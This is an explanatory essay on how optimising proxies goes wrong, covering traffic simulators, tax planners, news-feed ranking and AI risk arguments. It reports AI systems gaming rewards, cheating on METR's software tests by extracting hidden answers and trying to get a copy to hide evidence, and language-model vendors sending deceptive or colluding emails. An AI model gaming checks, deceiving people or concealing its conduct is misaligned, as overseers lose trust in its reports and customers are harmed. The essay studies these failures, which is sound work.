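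It applies to the council's simulator. Suppose drivers have always stayed on the main road until a jam delays them by ten minutes, because the side streets were unpredictable. A simulator fitted to records of this behaviour will predict few diversions. If the controller then makes the side streets reliably quick, drivers may divert after a two-minute delay. To foresee this, the council would need to know why drivers used to stay on the main road, and it can't learn that from records of when they left.

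Computer scientists study a narrower version called *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and co-authors introduced in 2016. In this model, people know the rule an algorithm will use to judge them, and they change the traits it measures whenever the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) gives credit scoring, loan approval and fraud detection as examples.

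Suppose the council gives hauliers a priority permit, worth £55 a week, if they make at least 20 trips outside the rush hour. Sending out an empty van costs a firm £10, so firms with 15 to 19 genuine trips will run empty vans to reach 20. The council notices and raises the threshold to 25. Now only firms with at least 20 genuine trips find the permit worthwhile, as the council intended, but those with 20 to 24 have to run empty vans to get a permit that their genuine trips would have earned under the old threshold. A small firm that pays £25 for each empty trip can afford only two, so with 20 genuine trips it loses the permit. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Milli and co-authors with the general point that making a rule robust to manipulation can impose unequal burdens.

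The developer who exploited a flaw in the council's scoring of street designs was also manipulating the system, but strategic responses are not always bad. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) contrasts job applicants who polish their CVs with applicants who work more on open-source software. Both groups may get a higher score from an employer, but the second group probably also become better programmers. Early models treated every response as manipulation, whereas *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows actions that raise a score to also improve the outcome it is supposed to predict. If hauliers move real deliveries out of the rush hour, the permit scheme has worked. The council should then publish the rule as widely as it can and focus on checking delivery receipts, so that an empty van no longer counts.

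It's less clear how cleverly people respond. In many models, everyone knows the rule perfectly and works out the best response to it. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from this ideal. The difference matters because a defence designed for people who game the rule perfectly can punish people who don't game it at all. Under the higher threshold, a firm with 22 genuine trips loses its permit if it never thinks of sending out empty vans.

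### When every driver makes a sensible choice

Traffic can get worse even when the forecasts are correct and nobody games the system. The standard example is Braess's paradox, which the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from the suburbs to the centre. The northern route begins with a narrow bridge, which takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow bridge, with the same travel times. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

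The council now opens a shortcut from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one, and using it takes no time. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges in about 40 minutes in total. With all 4,000 drivers on it, each bridge takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the 45 minutes on the wide road, so everyone ends up crossing both bridges. The trip now takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes, and nobody goes back to an old route because that would take 85.

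A navigation app that finds each user the fastest available route would recommend the shortcut to all 4,000 drivers. Every recommendation would be correct, and the app's measure of success for each trip is sound, since drivers do want to arrive sooner. But each driver who takes the shortcut slows down everyone else on the bridges, and that driver's own trip time doesn't include the delay to others.

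The controller could minimise total travel time instead. The best arrangement sends 500 drivers through the shortcut and splits the rest between the old routes. The average trip then takes 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than before the shortcut opened. But the 500 take only 45 minutes while the other 3,500 take 67.5, and any of the 3,500 could save over 20 minutes by ignoring the instructions and taking the shortcut. To maintain this arrangement, the council would have to stop them, charge for the shortcut or let drivers take turns using it. Closing the shortcut would add 19 seconds to the average trip but treat everyone alike, which many councils would find easier to defend.

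With 2,000 drivers, the same shortcut cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. So if the council tried it on a quiet Sunday, the results would favour building it. Gilbert criticises engineers for developing the parts of a self-driving car, such as route planning and computer vision, as separate modules and assuming that together they will amount to driving. The shortcut example supports a similar criticism about whole fleets, because a route planner can pass every test on one car and still fail when a city uses it.

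### Whose preferences count when preferences change?

Suppose the controller makes driving so convenient that a resident gives up cycling. At first she resents the busier streets. Five years later she enjoys her car and rates the roads highly. To judge whether the controller served her well, the council must decide which of her opinions counts.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built this problem into the usual model of reinforcement learning. Their version gives the person a changeable state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can alter it. If $R_p(t)$ is the reward that a person with state of mind $p$ assigns to what happens at step $t$, a designer can choose between at least three objectives:

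$$\sum_t R_{p_t}(t) \qquad \sum_t R_{p_{\text{end}}}(t) \qquad \sum_t R_{p_0}(t)$$

These judge each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, at the end, or at the start.

Judging each action by the person's preferences at the time seems the most natural option, and it resembles what a feed does when it learns from clicks, but it can reward a system for changing those preferences. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 points but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

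A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

Judging everything by final preferences gives the system even more freedom, because earlier objections no longer count. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to this objective, according to Carroll and colleagues, and can reward flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

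Judging a system by people's initial preferences is safer in one respect, because the system cannot gain by changing the standard. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, this objective rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind. It can also lead the system to change people so that they no longer hold the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable. Similarly, a traffic controller that still followed residents' wishes from 1960 might be making room for urban motorways.

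Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives. One judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. Another forbids the AI to alter the natural course of those preferences. The most cautious accepts a policy only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would prefer it to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction passes that test. Each of the eight either rewards influence that people may not want or rules out too much useful help.

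The comparison with inaction is especially awkward for a city because someone has to decide who gets the green light, whereas a chatbot can stay silent. An old fixed signal timetable shapes residents' habits just as a learned policy does, so the "without influence" baseline is just the council's earlier influence on them.

Mathematics alone does not determine which of these objectives is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case in which the influence looks desirable. A teacher may start a pupil on music that he dislikes at first and later loves. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to account for changing preferences. That is true of friends, who can usually tell when their help is unwelcome, but a controller that serves a million people has much less information to judge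 by.

### Could many successful systems add up to a worse society?

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. Recorded crime might fall and reported satisfaction rise while the things those numbers once stood for stagnate. Because people would increasingly rely on the same kinds of systems to understand what was going on, they could lose the ability to notice the difference, and later the ability to change course. (He described a separate danger from systems that seek influence for themselves.)

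Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop a broader argument that needs no misbehaving machine:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
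4. Where existing incentives already reward harmful results, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, for instance when firms use their profits to change the law.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

Each AI system might meet its own specification throughout. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. There have therefore been strong economic incentives to keep people productive and supply what they buy. As a partial precedent for losing such incentives, they point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to those citizens.

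Governments could tax AI profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. This shows that redistribution carries a risk, but not that the risk is greater than that of leaving the profits untaxed.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought the halfway condition was unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks, while people who had already lost the power to undo those harms would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that people might not have long to act. He also said his median expectation was that people would align AI with its users' intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

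In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Christiano explained why the loss might be permanent. Once people have delegated most work to a vast number of AI systems, they have no alternative workforce, and the systems could stop them from reversing the decision. This step assumes that the systems would resist, not just that their proxies are faulty.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But if institutions decay badly enough, they may stop supplying the investment, electricity and public order that further progress depends on.

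Drift may also stop by itself. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated people who compete on a proxy, such as scientists who compete on publications. Those who score badly risk dropping out, and newcomers copy the winners' practices, so even people who dislike the proxy face pressure to chase it. But corruption eventually settles at a level that depends on how much the proxy reveals about the real goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well.

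This result is less reassuring if AI systems replace the people. A police officer can refuse an order and a traffic engineer can quietly fix a bad junction, regardless of their targets. If the AI systems that replace them pursue only the target, one of the two restraints Braganza describes is gone. Developers might preserve it by training AI systems to have something like professional scruples, but they would have to do so deliberately.

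There is little evidence so far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These indicators would measure how far AI has displaced people, but not whether people were worse served. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack an outside standard for judging that.

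Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, looked for a related symptom in data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. States with greater administrative capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly visible AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such governments absorb failures internally, so the public never gets to debate them. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe. Comparing public records with internal fault logs would test the explanation better.

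Cities could collect more direct evidence of slow drift. Braganza notes that a measure stays informative as long as it plays little part in the competition. A council could ask a random sample of residents each year how well the streets serve them, and keep the answers out of every reward function, budget and bonus. The case for slow drift would be much stronger if these ratings fell in many cities while the figures on official dashboards improved, and if electing a new council made less and less difference to what the systems did. The case would be weaker if heavily automated cities continued to change course after elections as readily as other cities.

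## What did learning agents do when given proxies for traffic, pandemic and tax policy?

A council could use a yearly survey to compare its controller's score with what residents think of their streets, but a trend might take a decade to appear. The comparison is much quicker in a simulator. Researchers write two formulas, train the agent on one (the proxy) and use the other (the *true reward*) only to grade the result.

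Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran some of the first systematic experiments of this kind. They used four simulators: highway traffic, Covid-19 restrictions, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. Larger networks can represent more complicated policies, so size was their main measure of optimisation pressure. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

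### Three ways to get a reward wrong

Some of the proxies included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, such as by penalising lane changes too little. Pan and colleagues call this *misweighting*. In an *ontological* error, the designer chooses the wrong quantity to represent the right idea, such as average speed instead of commute time to judge congestion. In a *scope* error, the designer measures in too few places or over too short a time, as with the road sensors that missed congestion in the side streets.

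| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | – |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
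| Covid-19 | Harm to health penalised too little | Weights | No | – |
| Covid-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | – |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

Skalse and colleagues cite the five failures, in which larger networks earned a lower true reward. Three of the four proxies that used the wrong concept did harm, compared with one of the four that used the wrong weights, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to generalise from.

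In four of the five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call such a drop a *phase transition*. Networks below that size behaved acceptably, but larger ones switched strategies. A council that tested a small controller for a year, found it harmless and upgraded to a larger one would have had little warning of the change.

Neither of the two Riverraid proxies did harm as networks grew. One rewarded the plane for staying in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them points, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. (A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.) The other proxy did do harm when Pan and colleagues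 trained an agent for longer. Both scores improved at first, but then the true reward fell, so a proxy that withstands one kind of optimisation pressure can fail under another.

### The car that never merged

The clearest failure was on a simulated highway where cars join from a ramp. The simulated human drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they near the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars and receives only the positions and speeds of those cars and their nearest neighbours. The designers want short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy rewards high average speed.

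Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the automated cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and must slow to 27 to admit one more. If all 21 then travel at 27, the average speed is 27. If the extra car never moves, the average is $20 \times 30 / 21 = 28.6$, so the proxy is higher when the car stays on the ramp. At these speeds, stopping the car gives a higher average than admitting it whenever at least ten others are on the highway.

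Measuring commute time gives a different result. Over a stretch of 2,700 metres, the 20 drivers each save 10 seconds by not slowing down, or 200 seconds in total. Once the stopped car has waited longer than 200 seconds, the group is worse off overall. Average speed doesn't reflect this because a stationary car counts as zero metres per second however long it waits, whereas its commute time grows with every second.

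### Who decides what the true reward is?

In the pandemic simulator, whose population resembles that of Austin, Texas, the agent receives test results each day and then raises, lowers or maintains restrictions, which have five levels. The true reward combines health, economic and political costs. The proxy omits political costs, and the agent chose policies that made those costs high, as the theorem on omitted goods would suggest.

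Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this early tightening as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection may provoke public unrest.

Some public health officials would call the same result a success, because fewer people became seriously ill and restrictions were lighter on average. Whether the larger networks did worse depends on how much weight political cost deserves, and Pan and colleagues chose that weight when they wrote the formula for the true reward.

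The diabetes case is even more open to dispute. The proxy measured the risk of dangerously low or high blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin would pay for itself only by preventing at least one visit per 4,200 units or so, which it did not do. But a patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger networks' treatment and regard the proxy as the true objective.

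The merge case is much less vulnerable to this objection, since hardly anyone wants to sit on a ramp indefinitely.

### Could testers have noticed in time?

Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together over 30 simulated runs for each network they examined, early in training and again when the proxy reward had peaked. The correlation was usually lower at the second check but still strongly positive, even where the agent was exploiting the proxy. Of the cases they tested, only average speed in the traffic merge correlated negatively with the true reward.

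Checking the correlation is still worthwhile. The most highly correlated pairs produced no reward hacking, and the negatively correlated pair produced the most. A council could treat a weak correlation as a reason to stop, but a strong one proves little, as with the three timing plans.

The check also requires the true reward, which a real operator may rarely or never see. Pan and colleagues therefore tried detectors that don't need it. People first verify a small network that performs acceptably but not optimally. The detector then measures how differently a new network would act in the same situations and flags large differences as suspicious.

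A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector based on the average difference in behaviour scored 89% on a highway bottleneck but 45% on the pandemic task. Another, based on how much the difference varied during a run, scored 88% on the pandemic task but only 57% on the merge where sensors covered part of the road. All three detectors in the main comparison fell below 60% on at least one task, and an operator who doesn't know what is wrong with the proxy can't tell which detector to trust.

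These scores come from only 10 to 23 policies per task. One of the researchers labelled the policies by hand and dropped the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. Any such detector may also flag a policy that differs from the verified one because it is better. In the merge task with the average-speed proxy, the verified network had just four hidden units, so the detector might flag a policy that simply drove better.

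### A tax planner and taxpayers who learn together

The drivers in the traffic simulator followed fixed rules, so they could not look for ways around the controller. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a *planner* learns to set income tax rates for a small simulated economy, and the workers also learn how best to respond.

The workers collect wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. They differ in how much they earn from building a house, and the least skilled soon learn to gather materials and sell them to the most skilled. Each worker tries to maximise a utility of the form

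$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the worker's money after tax, $L$ is the total labour done so far, and $\eta$ controls how quickly extra money loses its value. A simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner chooses a rate for every income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

Zheng and colleagues had the planner maximise either an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity. Under the second objective, a tax schedule that raises equality by 10% and cuts productivity by 5% improves the score by 4.5%, since $1.10 \times 0.95 = 1.045$.

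Training two levels of learners at once is unstable. Whenever the planner changes the tax rates, the workers' existing behaviour stops being the best response, so the planner may reject a good schedule because the workers haven't adjusted to it yet. Zheng and colleagues staggered the training to deal with this. They phased in the penalty for labour first and then taxes, and exposed workers to highly random tax rates so that they learned to respond to almost any schedule. The planner started to optimise only after that.

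As a check, they ran the method on a much simpler economy in which 100 workers each make one decision and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the optimal tax. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the more complex economy with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by over 8% on weighted utility and over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

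The Saez formula performed worse partly because it assumes that workers don't affect one another. When the planner raised the tax rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the poorest workers earned less, even though the higher rate never applied to them.

The workers also learned to game the schedule in one setting, where the planner taxed middle incomes at higher rates than low or high ones. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% above that. A worker who earns 120 coins in each of two years pays 44 a year, or 88 in total. A worker who earns 240 in one year and nothing in the next pays 72. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income in this way without prompting, but the planner still outperformed the other tax systems. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a simplified version of the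 US federal schedule, where rates only rise with income and bunching income into one year saves nothing.

They argue that their framework escapes the Lucas critique, because workers adapt to each new tax instead of repeating past behaviour. This is true of the behaviour the simulator allows. The workers can move, gather, trade and build, but they can't emigrate, hire an accountant or lobby for an exemption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise cautions that the planner's lead depends on workers not responding in ways the simulator leaves out, and on the choice of welfare function. That choice also affects how the older tax systems rank. The Saez tax always beat the federal schedule on weighted utility, but it often lost to it on equality times productivity.

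Zheng and colleagues trained the AI Economist's planner on the same measure of welfare that they used to judge its results, so the experiment did not test a faulty proxy. It suggests what a planner might achieve if its values were already fully specified. Zheng and colleagues write that the results are not ready for use as real public policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), declines to endorse its learned policies for that purpose.

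*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the idea with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, each with a short biography and an income drawn from US census data, decide how many hours to work. Another copy of the model proposes tax rates and receives the results. With seven tax brackets, the model's schedule raised welfare 93% above its level under current US rates, while a tuned version of the Saez approach raised it 114%. These results are at odds with the abstract, which claims an improvement over the Saez tax.

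Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, though nobody had programmed them to form a majority. They held their own utility at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. A city that let residents vote on its controller's objective could have the same problem, for instance if two districts agreed to send their traffic through a third.

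### Language models with something to sell

Simulated markets test proxies more directly, because real firms use sales and clicks as proxies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each round, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the winning version. A separate model checked the results for false or harmful content, and human evaluators validated those checks.

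With the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained version's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of the time, and misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The abstract reports these rises in disinformation and misrepresentation as increases of 188.6% and 14.0%, which sound larger because the starting rates were low. It also pairs some gains from one model or training method with harms from another.

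In one exception to the trend, Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Competition for an audience can evidently improve or worsen a model's behaviour, but in most of El and Zou's comparisons it worsened, even with explicit instructions to stay truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found that training for persuasion alone can produce misaligned behaviour, and that safeguards can reduce it.

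El and Zou tested whether real people would react like the simulated ones. People compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether buyers would have noticed the false ones.

Language models can also behave badly in a market without being trained to. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 13 models that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Each business started with $500. The instructions asked the models to run it profitably and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion. The models could email one another, and 12.6% of their 2,583 emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. In one email, a Claude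 model invited a Gemini model to agree to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water.

Such an agreement is not a failure for the machine's owner, at least until a regulator finds out. The loss falls on the customers, and an instruction to make a profit does not mention them. Evidence is mixed on whether using a different model for each seller reduces collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which simulates a market with two sellers, finds that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion, but Li and colleagues cite work by Keppo and co-authors in which mixing models weakened it.

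About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, many of which may have been careless. All 137 false claims about payments concerned something the model could have checked in its own bank records. When a misaligned email had a readable summary of the model's reasoning, the summary confirmed a bad intention only 15% of the time. On a sample of 50 emails, the automatic labelling agreed with one of the researchers 92% of the time, but it missed over 40% of the emails that the researcher considered misaligned.

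### Does greater capability remove the problem?

The reward was the only information the networks in the highway simulator had about what their designers wanted. A modern language model can read its instructions and often infer what their author meant, so it seems plausible that more capable systems would stop exploiting faulty proxies on their own.

The vending experiment gives little support to this hope. Li and colleagues ranked twelve of the models by how much money they made when running a business alone, and compared the ranking with their rates of misaligned email. The correlation was close to zero (−0.07), but twelve models are a small sample, and they differed in training as well as in capability. Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of capability by varying network size within one task, although their networks were tiny by current standards.

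*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, including 16 new first-hand accounts. One game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data have not removed such failures and can make them worse. The collection cannot show how common the failures are, because it includes only surprising cases. Some of the surprises were welcome, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that professional players first took for a mistake and later began to study. The same kind of search produced both the failures and the welcome surprises, so a designer who suppresses every unexpected solution will lose some good ones.

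In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its capability (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

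The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Passing a test is a proxy for being able to do the work, and GPT-5.6 was good enough at passing tests by other means that the proxy stopped being informative.

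The rate of cheating that METR detected was higher than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. This does not establish that capability was the cause, since METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat. It does show that a model can be capable enough to do long software tasks and still use methods that the instructions rule out. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

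METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught worse behaviour. It would be more worried by a future model that appeared to cheat much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, outside testers can't rule out such concealment by examining a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

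## What have deployed systems shown?

Outside a simulator, nobody has a formula for the true reward of a news feed or a welfare office, so researchers have to measure what people wanted in other ways, such as asking users about the posts they saw, reading patients' medical records or timing a car through a set of junctions. They also have to establish that the optimisation caused the harm. People argued about politics long before news feeds existed, so angry posts in a feed don't prove that its ranking made anyone angrier.

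### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to one another. Research had suggested that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than interaction. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

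The new target was "meaningful social interactions". An internal scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The scale did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, so before the multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a post that provoked 20 long, furious comments would earn 600.

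The change partly worked. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers blamed the heavy weight the ranking gave to reshared posts, which contained an unusual amount of misinformation and abuse. They also heard from political parties that had adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

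The party made that estimate itself, and some of the other evidence is even weaker. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking. Facebook replied in a statement to Fox Business that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, 2021).

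The best evidence that the ranking did some harm comes from Facebook's own attempts to fix it. One part of the formula ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing that part for civic and health information slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if that meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", so the proxy was now limiting how far Facebook would fix the ranking. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The announced purpose of the 2018 change was to improve users' wellbeing, but Hagey and Horwitz report no estimate of its effect on wellbeing.

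YouTube has replaced its proxy more than once. It ranked videos largely by clicks until 2012, which rewarded misleading titles, and then by watch time. Later it asked viewers to rate videos and trained a model to predict the ratings, so that it could favour time people considered well spent. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, described these changes in a 2021 company post. He also wrote that a 2019 change had cut Americans' viewing of "borderline" videos through recommendations outside their subscriptions by 70%. That is the company's own figure, and it covers only the route YouTube had restricted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

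### Do users want what engagement ranking picks?

Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry people will find angry tweets in both lists, so a difference between the lists comes from the ranking and not just from whom the person follows.

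The results are in standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a shift of 0.24 moves a median tweet to about the 59th percentile.

| Tweets picked by Twitter's ranking, compared with the most recent ones | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
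| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users were slightly happier with the ranked tweets than with the recent ones. The ranking failed on politics, where it chose tweets that people wanted less. In Twitter's internal experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site, and a manager who saw only that figure would have had no reason to treat politics differently.

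One possible remedy is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting lists were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy if the goal includes citizens tolerating one another. Choosing the less hostile tweets when several were equally wanted removed much of the problem.

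The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the experiment captured their feeds at only one point in time. The simulated list was chosen from only twenty tweets, half of them selected for engagement, and few of those twenty may have been civil tweets from the other side.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Reactions to single tweets may not add up to a lasting change of mind. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users saw different political content and engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Three later experiments, all run independently of the platforms, complicate that result.

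In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. The extension moved these posts down for one group and inserted more of them for another.

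X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on three platforms around the 2024 election. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, another did the same and also moved down posts with insults and outrage, and a third added news from 95 credible outlets.

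| Experiment | Participants and length | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, one week of changed feeds | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 cooler with more | No significant change |
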